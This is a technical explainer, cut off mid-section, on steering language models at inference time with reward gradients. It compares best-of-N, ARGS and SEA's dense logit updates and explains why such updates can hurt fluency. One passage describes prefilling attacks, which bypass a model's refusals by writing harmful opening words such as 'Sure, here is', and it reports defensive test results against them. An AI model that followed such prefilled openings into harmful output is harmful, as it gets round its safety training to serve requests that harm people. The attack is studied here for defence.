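# Steering language models with reward gradients: why changing every token's logits can damage fluency, and what sparse interventions gain and lose

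## How a reward model can steer a language model while it writes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Developers usually shape such a model by training, which changes its numerical weights. Inference-time alignment leaves those weights frozen and intervenes only while the model generates a response. Most versions use a second network, the reward model, to rate how well a response fits human preferences. Some also compute how the reward would change if the text changed, and shift the language model's logits in the direction that should increase the reward. This can raise the reward, but it can also make the text much less fluent, so researchers disagree about where and how often to intervene.

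### From logits to text

The units are tokens: words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary $V$ is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has about 128,000 of them, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Given a prompt $x$ and the response tokens already written, $y_{<t}$, the model outputs one raw score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, $z_t(v)$. The softmax function turns them into the next-token distribution by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

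$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp z_t(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp z_t(u)}$$

Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is given the prompt "Is it safe to drink wine with these pills?" and assigns logits of 2 to "Yes", 1 to "Maybe" and 0 to "No". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves them unchanged.

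The decoding program then draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Once "Yes" is in the response, the model conditions every later token distribution on it. An edit at one position therefore affects every later position, and ordinary decoding never revises an earlier token.

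The simplest way to alter the distribution is to divide every logit by a temperature, $\tau$, before the softmax. At $\tau = 0.5$ the toy probabilities sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at $\tau = 2$ they flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

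Using natural logarithms, the toy distribution has an entropy of 0.83, the sharpened version 0.44, and the flattened version 1.02, which is close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) present two of the steering methods compared here. Both methods use entropy as a sign of uncertainty to guide where they intervene.

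The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a changed distribution $q$ has moved from the original:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{v} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

If an intervention swaps the probabilities of "Yes" and "Maybe", the divergence is 0.42. If it swaps "Yes" and "No", the divergence is 1.15, because most of the probability moves to a token that had very little. Entropy stays at 0.83 after either swap, so it doesn't measure this kind of change.

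### What a reward model scores

A reward model begins with human comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a network to output a single number, $r(x, y)$, that is higher for the preferred responses. The usual statistical link is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_a$ to response $y_b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

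A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the annotators' actual choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and average rewards from two different reward models are not comparable.

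Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer computes a score from the internal state at the last token, after the model has processed the prompt and the entire response. The training pairs also consist of complete responses, so the model learns to score finished text. Some variants score each token or reasoning step, mostly for problems with checkable answers, but scoring the whole response is more common.

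The reward model's score can also be wrong. The reward model trained for the experiments in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) agreed with the human choice in 74.58% of validation pairs. Later models do better. The Llama 3.1 8B version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family that several of the newer steering experiments use, scores 84.1 on the benchmark RewardBench v2, against 73.1 for its predecessor of the same size.

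### The target distribution

Maximising the reward alone would favour whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, readable or not. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[r(x, y)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The solution is the original distribution over whole responses, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

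$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\alpha\, r(x, y)\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\alpha\, r(x, y)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When $\alpha$ is zero, the original model is unchanged, and as $\alpha$ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) divides the reward by a coefficient $\beta$, so its $\beta$ is $1/\alpha$, whereas Hu and colleagues use $\beta$ for the multiplier $\alpha$.

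The toy example shows this trade-off. Suppose each one-token answer is a complete response, with a reward of 0 for "Yes", 1 for "Maybe" and 2 for "No". Reweighting then amounts to adding $\alpha r$ to each logit. At $\alpha = 1$, all three logits are 2, so each answer has a probability of one third. At $\alpha = 2$, "Yes" and "No" swap their original probabilities, which gives "No" a probability of 0.665.

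| Steering strength | Yes | Maybe | No | Average reward | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.42 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.58 | 1.15 |

With $\alpha = 1$ in the penalty, the objective is 0.42 for the first row, 0.69 for the second and 0.42 for the third, so the even split scores highest. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective in general. For any candidate $q$, the objective equals $\frac{1}{\alpha} \log Z(x)$ minus $\frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q$ is $\pi^*$. Physicists call this form of $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language-model researchers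 largely rediscovered it on their own, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

### Why exact sampling is out of reach

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is hard to compute for responses longer than one token because it sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ different responses of only twenty tokens.

Generating from left to right does not avoid the sum. The exact next-token distribution under the target is

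$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi}\big[\exp(\alpha\, r(x, y))\big]$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the original model might continue after $y_t$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that this factor is exactly what a token-by-token sampler needs, and that computing it is intractable. In the wine example "No" seems the safe way to begin, yet a longer response could continue "No problem, enjoy both." Its worth as a first token depends on text that does not exist yet.

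$Z(x)$ cancels in the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, which offers a partial way around the problem. Faria and Smith use this in a sampler that repeatedly rewrites a response from a random position onward, then accepts or rejects each rewrite mainly according to the change in reward. The samples approach $\pi^*$ as the number of rewrites grows, so greater accuracy takes more computation. Gradient methods start from the gradient of $\log \pi^*$ with respect to the response, which also lacks $Z(x)$ because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt.

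### Reranking, rescoring and following the gradient

Best-of-N is the simplest approximation. The program samples $N$ complete responses from the original model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward model scores only complete responses, as it was trained to do, and every candidate is unedited output. However, the method succeeds only if at least one sample happens to be good. If the original model produces a good response with probability $p$, the chance of at least one among $N$ samples is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $N = 64$, that chance is 47% when $p$ is one in a hundred and 6% when $p$ is one in a thousand.

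Under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed, Faria and Smith show that best-of-N roughly matches $\pi^*$ with a steering strength that rises slowly with $N$. If rewards follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a strength of about 2.2 for 64 samples and 3.5 for 4,096. A larger $N$ also makes it more likely that the chosen sample scored highest because of an error in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking.

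ARGS, the 2024 method of Khanov and colleagues, moved the reward model inside the decoding loop. At each position it

1. takes the $k$ tokens that the language model ranks highest (a top-k mask);
2. appends each candidate in turn to the text so far and has the reward model score the result;
3. adds $w$ times that reward to the language model's own score for the candidate;
4. picks the candidate with the highest sum, or samples from a softmax over the $k$ sums.

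The weight $w$ serves the same purpose as $\alpha$, and the sum would be the exact reweighting if the response ended at that token. Usually the response continues, so the reward model has to score unfinished responses, which makes its scores noisy.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward rose by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of comparisons. When $w$ became too large, responses fit their prompts less well, and past a certain point the reward itself fell. The other drawback is the computation required. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) note in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* that this style of scoring needs a separate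 pass through the reward model for every candidate token.

A program can use the reward gradient to estimate the effects of many token changes at once, instead of testing candidates one at a time. The reward model receives each token as a row of $|V|$ numbers, a single 1 and the rest 0. If the entries can take fractional values, the row becomes a soft token, a weighted mixture of vocabulary entries, and the reward becomes differentiable. One backward pass through the reward model then gives a derivative for every vocabulary entry at every position. For a response of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 12.8 million estimates of how the reward would change if a little weight moved toward a particular token. ARGS would need $k$ passes for a single position. However, the estimates hold only for small shifts, and replacing one whole token with another is a large shift, so they may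 not predict its effect accurately.

Reward gradients are appealing because they can point toward text that the original model would rarely sample. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take a response from the original model and repeatedly adjust the logits at all of its positions together, using noisy gradient steps (Langevin updates). This intervention is dense because it changes the next-token distribution at every position. Lin and Zhang use the gradient sparsely, to choose tokens for insertion at a few uncertain positions, and use the model's own distribution elsewhere. They also contend that updating logits directly, as Yuan and colleagues do, often produces incoherent text.

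### Measuring fluency

Fluent text is grammatical and coherent from sentence to sentence, and it reads as if a competent writer wrote it. It need not be true, helpful or safe. Researchers mostly measure fluency in three ways, each of which misses something that matters for steered text.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the tokens of a text:

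$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a perplexity of 4.1, the same as an even choice among about four tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and repetition is very predictable. In one of Khanov and colleagues' examples, greedy decoding produced a reply about Christmas lights that contained three questions about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect. Every token in that reply was the model's most probable choice, so perplexity would hardly reveal the repetition.

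Repetition measures detect such loops. Khanov and colleagues count the distinct sequences of two, three and four tokens in a response, divide each count by the total number of sequences of that length, and multiply the three fractions. A response that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1, even if it is a random string of unrelated words. An intervention that scatters odd tokens through a response can therefore improve its score.

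Judge ratings come from people or, more often, from another language model. Lin and Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, score responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. A judge can notice loops and word salad, but its single score combines fluency with other qualities. Khanov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness, and didn't mention fluency. A drop in such a score may reflect broken grammar or well-formed sentences that give worse advice.

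## The case for updating the logits at every position

Yuan and colleagues argue for dense gradient updates on the grounds that best-of-N works poorly when the base model (the frozen language model) rarely writes a good response. To measure this, they found the smallest $N$ at which best-of-N produced a safe response to each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The lower the probability that the base model gave to safe responses, the larger $N$ had to be. Lin and Zhang reject dense updates but accept this part of the argument.

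Yuan and colleagues presented Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA) at NeurIPS in 2025. The method uses reward gradients to revise a draft, rather than drawing samples until one is good.

### The ancestor: COLD decoding

SEA builds on the code of an older method, which Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced in *COLD Decoding* to make GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write text under constraints, such as including a list of given words or supplying the missing middle of a story. They had no reward model and were not trying to match human preferences. Left-to-right decoding handles the story task badly because the model writes the middle without taking the ending into account. So they gave each constraint a differentiable score, added the scores, and moved the logits of the whole passage along the gradient of the sum, with random noise, for 2,000 steps. One score rewarded fluency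 by comparing the distribution at each position with the one GPT2-XL predicted from the preceding tokens.

The fluency score alone wasn't enough to keep the text fluent, because the other constraints competed with it, so Qin and colleagues added a top-k mask when turning the final logits into text. On the word-list task, COLD included 94.5% of the required words, against 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for that task. Even with the mask, COLD's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 against 29 and a human fluency rating of 2.07 against 2.53 on a three-point scale. On the story task, dropping any one of three constraints improved the grammar rating but made the story less coherent overall.

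### How SEA changes a draft

SEA replaces COLD's task-specific constraints with a reward model. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The base model drafts a response of $T$ tokens, and the program stores the logits from every position in a table with $T$ rows and $|V|$ columns.
2. The program turns each row into a soft token and feeds the sequence to both the base model and the reward model.
3. A backward pass through the two networks gives a derivative for every logit in the table.
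4. The program moves all the logits a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and adds random noise.
5. After a fixed number of such updates, the program picks one token from each row and joins them into text.

In the main experiments, four of these chains ran in parallel from separate starting points.

The objective comes from the target distribution $\pi^*$, the base model's distribution reweighted by reward. Define the energy of a response as

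$$E(x, y) = -\log \pi(y \mid x) - \alpha\, r(x, y), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x, y))}{Z(x)}$$

A response has low energy if the base model finds it likely and the reward model scores it highly. Writing $z^{(n)}$ for the table of logits after $n$ updates, $\eta$ for the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ for the noise, the Langevin update is

$$z^{(n+1)} = z^{(n)} - \eta\, \nabla_z E\big(x, z^{(n)}\big) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

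The signs in Yuan and colleagues' printed formulas are inconsistent. They define the energy as $\log \pi + \alpha r$ and then subtract its gradient, which would lower both the likelihood and the reward. Rewards rose during SEA's runs, so the error is presumably only in the notation. The version above puts the minus signs inside the energy, as Qin and colleagues do. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same convention in *∇-Reasoner*, a later method that also optimises logits with reward gradients.

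Yuan and colleagues report $1/\alpha = 0.1$, so the coefficient $\alpha$ is 10. Under the target distribution, one extra point of reward then offsets a response being about 22,000 times less likely under the base model.

The updates include noise because the aim is to sample. Without it, they would head for the nearest low point of the energy. With suitable noise and shrinking steps, a long enough chain visits points in proportion to their probability under the target. SEA runs for a fixed number of steps, typically too few for convergence. It also uses Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each logit, so its updates are not textbook Langevin steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a further gap in the convergence theory, which is that their proof assumes a language model's inputs can be extended to points between actual tokens. SEA's output is therefore safer to treat as an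 improved draft than as an exact sample from $\pi^*$.

The wine example shows how an update can favour a token that the base model rarely chooses. The logits for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" are 2, 1 and 0, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Take $\alpha = 2$, a step size of 1 and no noise. For a one-token response, the change in the logit of token $v$ is

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_v} = p_v\,(s_v - \bar{s}), \qquad s_v = \log \pi(v \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x, v)$$

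where $p_v$ is the token's current probability in the soft token and $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s_v$ under those probabilities. The first update changes the logits to 1.72, 1.14 and 0.14. "No" has twice the reward of "Maybe" but gets almost the same push, because the softmax scales each push by the token's current probability. Its push grows as it becomes more likely. After three updates "Maybe" has the highest logit, and after seven "No" does. Best-of-N can select "No" only if the base model happens to sample it, which it does 9% of the time.

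### Soft tokens and the straight-through estimator

A language model normally looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each input token. Qin and colleagues instead fed their networks a weighted average of embeddings. In the wine example, that average would be 66.5% of the embedding for "Yes", 24.5% of the one for "Maybe" and 9% of the one for "No". This mixture is not the embedding of any word, and the networks were not trained on such mixtures.

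SEA uses the straight-through estimator to avoid this. The networks receive the single highest-scoring token on the forward pass, and the program computes the gradient as if they had received the mixture. Wang and colleagues write it out for their own method. With $p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau)$ and $e_{v^*}$ for the row that has a 1 at the highest-scoring token and 0 elsewhere, the input at position $t$ is

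$$\tilde{y}_t = e_{v^*} + p_t - \mathrm{sg}(p_t)$$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) returns its argument unchanged, but the program treats the result as a constant when taking derivatives. The last two terms cancel in value, so the reward model receives an ordinary token. Only the middle term has a derivative, so the gradient is that of the mixture.

The gradient therefore describes small shifts toward other tokens, but the reward model's input changes only in whole tokens. In the wine example, the input stays "Yes" and the reward stays 0 through the first two updates, even though the logits are changing. At the third update, the input becomes "Maybe" and the reward rises to 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the top token rarely changed, and they saved computation by reusing each gradient until the token changed.

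The method also requires the base model and the reward model to have the same vocabulary. Each column of the logit table stands for one token. If column 5,000 stood for "pill" in one network and "river" in the other, adding their gradients would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation. Yuan and colleagues met it in their main experiments by pairing Llama 3 base models with a reward model from the same family. Best-of-N does not need a shared vocabulary, because a program can convert finished text into the reward model's tokens.

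### Masks and a final rewrite

SEA uses a top-k mask as well as the energy to keep text fluent. Following COLD, it applies the mask both while updating the logits and while choosing the final tokens. The reported settings are $k = 10$ for safety and truthfulness and $k = 1000$ for mathematics. With Llama 3's vocabulary, $k = 10$ excludes more than 99.99% of tokens at each position.

At $k = 10$, every token must be among the base model's top ten choices, so the method is more limited by the base model than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as unconstrained by the base model's capability. It can still combine those choices in unusual ways. Ten options at each of fifty positions allow $10^{50}$ responses, most of which the base model would practically never sample. But even if each token is plausible where it appears, the whole response may not make sense.

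The second safeguard comes after the gradient updates. SEA must set a response's length in advance, so the text may stop mid-sentence or continue after the answer is complete. The base model therefore rewrites the result. One version of the rewriting prompt contains instructions to fix repetitive language and finish incomplete sentences. Another also includes the original question, with instructions to improve fluency without shortening the answer. Both include an instruction to preserve the original meaning.

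The rewrite makes SEA's results harder to interpret, because the base model generates the final wording by ordinary decoding. Good scores are evidence that the whole pipeline works, but they don't show that the updated logits produced fluent text by themselves. Yuan and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) cover the starting point, the reward term, the base-model term and the noise, but not the rewrite. Lin and Zhang object that the rewrite makes output quality depend on the base model again, when gradient updates were supposed to remove that dependence.

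Some errors also remain in the published examples. When asked what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, the SEA pipeline produced the sentence "Which is the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model of particle physics." Best-of-64 stated the same fact without a grammatical mistake.

### Results on safety, truthfulness and mathematics

The strongest results are on AdvBench. Yuan and colleagues tested three Llama models trained on example responses (the "base" models below) and one instruction-tuned model with further safety training. A separate classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The table also includes the best result among the other steering methods they tried.

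| Model | Before steering | Best-of-64 | Best other method | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 65.96% | 43.85% | 24.81% (chunk-level beam search) | 5.58% |
| 3B base | 50.77% | 28.27% | 22.50% (ARGS) | 6.92% |
| 8B base | 14.42% | 8.85% | 6.00% (rejection sampling) | 3.85% |
| 1B instruction-tuned | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% (ARGS) | 0.19% |

*Share of responses to AdvBench requests that the classifier judged harmful.*

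For the 1B base model, SEA cut harmful responses from 343 to 29 out of 520. The paper's headline figure is a 77.51% relative improvement over the second-best method, chunk-level beam search, which extends several partial responses a few tokens at a time and keeps those with the highest rewards. The drop in percentage points is largest for the weakest model and almost zero for the model with safety training, as one would expect if search fails mainly because good samples are rare. But the classifier measures only harm, so a clumsy refusal passes as easily as a well-written one.

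Yuan and colleagues tested SEA on 100 questions sampled from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had separate models judge the answers. SEA raised the share of truthful answers from 59% to 78% on the 1B base model, from 64% to 80% on the 3B model, from 62% to 76% on the 8B model and from 72% to 89% on the instruction-tuned model. Nearly all the answers were also informative. SEA's margins over search methods were smaller, as best-of-64 also reached 78% on the 1B base model and rejection sampling reached 86% on the instruction-tuned one. With 100 questions, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

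SEA also had the highest diversity score on all four models, between 0.87 and 0.91, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the unsteered models and 0.81 to 0.85 for Best-of-64. Yuan and colleagues present this as a wider range of vocabulary. The score is the repetition measure that Khanov and colleagues used for ARGS, so any text that doesn't repeat itself scores well. SEA's rewrite prompt includes an instruction to reduce repetition, so the rewrite may account for some or all of the increase.

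The mathematics results are less convincing. On 200 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, SEA raised the 1B instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 27.5% to 32.0%, a gain of nine correct answers that could be due to chance. Best-of-64 scored only 16.0% on the same problems, but the baselines look odd. Best-of-8 had an average reward of 4.84, against 6.19 for the unsteered model, although the best of eight samples should on average score at least as well as a single sample from the same distribution. The best-of-8 and unsteered runs probably used different sampling settings. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, SEA raised accuracy from 32% to 58%, and best-of-64 came within a percentage point of that.

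Speed counts in SEA's favor, even though the method runs backward passes through two networks. Each update changes every position at once, whereas ordinary decoding needs one pass for each new token. The reward on AdvBench settled after roughly 30 to 60 updates. With an 8B base model and a 3B reward model, SEA averaged 9.2 seconds per response at 50 updates, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64 and 63 seconds for ARGS. Cutting the run to ten updates reduced SEA's time to 5.8 seconds and left the harmful rate almost unchanged, at 4.04%. SEA used more memory than best-of-64, at about 48 gigabytes per processor compared with 28.

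The energy can also combine several rewards by adding their terms. Yuan and colleagues tried this with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Using both reward models, SEA won 80% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. With the helpfulness model alone, it won 82% and 71%.

### Why change the late tokens as well

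The argument so far applies to any method that finds rare, good responses. Yuan and colleagues give a further reason for editing every position, based on how safety training works. They cite earlier research showing that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. A trained model refuses because it begins with words such as "I can't", and the rest of the response follows from that opening. In a prefilling attack, the attacker bypasses the refusal by writing the first words of the response, such as "Sure, here is". Ordinary decoding then continues from the harmful opening, and best-of-N samples continuations that nearly all start from it too.

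SEA updates the later positions directly, so the response can turn into a refusal at any point. Wang and colleagues split the gradient at a given position into three terms, which come from the preceding tokens, the base model's predictions of the following tokens, and the reward for the whole response. The second and third terms allow later text to change the choice of an earlier token, which ordinary decoding never does.

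As evidence, Yuan and colleagues measured how far SEA moved the next-token distribution at each position of a response to a request for a hacking script. By the final update, the KL divergence from the starting distribution was around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some of the late ones. Other examples showed a similarly even spread. These are large changes. Putting all the probability on a token that started at 0.7% would produce a divergence of 5, and a divergence of 8 would require a token that started at 0.03%.

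A large divergence can reflect a change for the better or for the worse. To find out which, Yuan and colleagues looked at the tokens that gained the most probability and found words associated with refusal throughout the response. At the first position, "However" gained the most, but its probability rose only from 0.022% to 0.26%, so sampling from the full distribution would still select it only about once in 385 tries. The gains show the direction of the updates, but they don't establish that the response will contain those words.

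A prefilling attack on 50 AdvBench requests tested this directly, using harmful openings of three lengths. Best-of-N became more vulnerable as the openings grew longer, while attacks on SEA succeeded at roughly the same rate. On the 1B instruction-tuned model, no attack succeeded against SEA at any length. On the 1B base model, attacks with a seven-token harmful opening succeeded about 86% less often against SEA than against best-of-32. This supports the claim about late positions for small models, although Lin and Zhang later found best-of-64 safer than SEA under prefilling attacks on an 8B model.

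A method can use gradients from later tokens without keeping a whole response built from edited logits. Wang and colleagues optimise the logits of a full draft but use the result to choose only its first token. If that token differs from the original, the base model generates a new continuation by ordinary decoding, and the program keeps the change only if the new response has a higher reward. They then repeat the process from the next token. They chose this slower method because they think optimising a whole sequence at once is unstable and often produces broken text.

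## Why gradient updates to logits tend to produce incoherent text

Lin and Zhang blame incoherent text for SEA's weak results. In their helpfulness tests on an 8B Llama model, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave SEA's responses an average score of 7.34 out of 10, against 8.03 for the unsteered model. But their scoring prompt covers accuracy, depth, harmlessness and similar qualities, not fluency, so incoherent text may not be the reason for the lower score. They also say little about how a gradient update would make text incoherent.

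Much of the explanation comes from research on reward models and diffusion language models. A diffusion language model starts from fully masked text and fills in several positions at a time, so it has many of the same problems as a dense logit update. Of the six plausible mechanisms, some are mathematical facts and others are closer to guesses. SEA already has safeguards against several.

### Soft tokens that match no word

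A soft token may not resemble any word. For example, the average of the embeddings for "hot" and "cold" may not be near the embedding for "lukewarm". The gradient at such a point may be a direction for improving an input that no text could produce.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, define two errors that can result. Let $E_k$ be the embedding of token $k$, $e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k p_k E_k$ the soft token, and $e_{\text{hard}}$ the embedding of the token that the program actually picks. Then

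$$\text{vocabulary error} = \min_k \lVert e_{\text{soft}} - E_k \rVert, \qquad \text{approximation error} = \lVert e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}} \rVert$$

Vocabulary error matters when the reward model receives the mixture. The straight-through estimator, which SEA uses, removes this error by giving the reward model a real token. But the program then computes the gradient at that token and applies it to the mixture, which introduces an approximation error equal to the distance between that token and the mixture. Both errors are zero when one token has all the probability, and they tend to grow as the distribution spreads out.

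The networks never saw soft tokens in training. The claim that this harms the gradient rests partly on an assumption. Tejaswi and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward becomes less reliable as the input moves away from real embeddings. They measured the approximation error during generation and found that it was largest at the start, when every position was still masked, and then fell towards zero. They did not test whether a larger error made the text less fluent.

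Their results also count against the strongest version of the objection, because they suggest that the gradient from a soft token can be useful even though it is unreliable. On prompts from RewardBench 2, with a 7B diffusion model at a temperature of 0.7, they took the best of four responses from each method. Feeding the reward model pure soft tokens gave an average reward of 3.95, compared with 3.62 for the straight-through estimator and 2.99 for best-of-4 without gradients. At a temperature of 0.1, soft tokens averaged 2.19, which was still better than plain best-of-4 but below the straight-through estimator's 2.95. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that feeding soft tokens back into a diffusion model makes its output more consistent.

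A low temperature is another safeguard, because it makes the soft token almost identical to a real one. Yuan and colleagues used temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 for the reward model's input. At 0.1, the soft token in the wine example is 99.995% "Yes". But the low temperature also weakens the gradient, making the reward gradient for the "Maybe" logit about 300 times smaller. Adam, the optimiser in SEA, can compensate by taking larger steps for logits with small gradients.

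### A local slope and a whole-token jump

Even with a real token as input, the gradient describes only what happens nearby. Suppose the program replaces token $a$ at position $t$ with token $v$. Let $e_a$ and $e_v$ now be the rows with a single 1 that represent these tokens, $g_t$ the gradient of the reward with respect to row $t$, and $H_{tt}$ the matrix of second derivatives. For a smooth reward model, the Taylor expansion of the new reward is

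$$r(x, y') = r(x, y) + (g_{t,v} - g_{t,a}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_v - e_a)^\top H_{tt}\,(e_v - e_a) + \dots$$

A gradient method uses only the first-order term $g_{t,v} - g_{t,a}$ and ignores the higher-order terms. This is safe for small enough steps, because halving a step cuts the second-order term to a quarter. But a finished text contains only whole tokens, so every swap covers a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ between one-hot vectors, whether the new token is a synonym or nonsense. The ignored terms therefore need not be small.

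A hypothetical reward shows how the gradient estimate can fail. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the new token in a mixture with the old one, and suppose the reward changes by $2\lambda - 3\lambda^2$. The slope at $\lambda = 0$ is 2, so the estimated gain from a full swap is 2 points, but the swap ($\lambda = 1$) actually lowers the reward by 1 point. The reward is highest at $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which is impossible in actual text because each position holds a single token.

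Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial, describes the expansion as technically invalid for discrete tokens and notes that it has no formal guarantees. *Discrete Guidance Matching* (2025) also rejects it as inappropriate in that setting. But *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) compared the first-order estimate with exact guidance in all of its experiments and found equal sample quality in most cases. The derivative exists because a neural network can process fractional inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to predict the reward at the next whole token. Good results with one predictor don't show how well the estimate works for a chat reward model scoring a long response.

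Researchers use gradient updates despite the risk of incoherent text because exact scoring requires too much computation. According to *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024), exact scoring takes one forward pass for every vocabulary entry at every position.

*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the error of a Taylor approximation grows with guidance strength in continuous diffusion models, which limits how strongly a gradient can steer them.

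Changing many positions at once adds another source of error, because the gradient at each position treats the rest of the response as fixed and so omits interactions between changes. Ten changed positions have 45 pairwise interactions, and a hundred have 4,950. Most are probably negligible, but grammar depends on some of them. Replacing "New York" with "Los Angeles" is harmless, but changing only one word gives "Los York" or "New Angeles". Each swap looks bad by itself, and the gradient has no term for the benefit of making both.

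These problems come from the discrete tokens, not the logits themselves. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) argues that differentiating through discrete input tokens adds a lot of noise to the gradient, and recommends correcting the predicted logits instead because they vary smoothly. Sparse methods also rely on a gradient approximation. Lin and Zhang choose tokens using a gradient formula that, by their account, works well only for very small steps.

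One safeguard is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient along the way, as SEA does. This helps the logits follow the slope as it changes, but the reward model's input still jumps whenever the top token changes. Wang and colleagues check more directly by swapping in a new token and scoring the resulting text before accepting it. A wrong estimate then wastes computation, but it changes the response only if the reward model also scores the new text higher.

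### Tokens that clash with each other

Suppose a sentence needs a city, which is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". The first word is then equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second is equally likely to be "York" or "Angeles". If the program draws the two words independently, each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. Half the time the result is "New Angeles" or "Los York", even though the probabilities at each position are correct.

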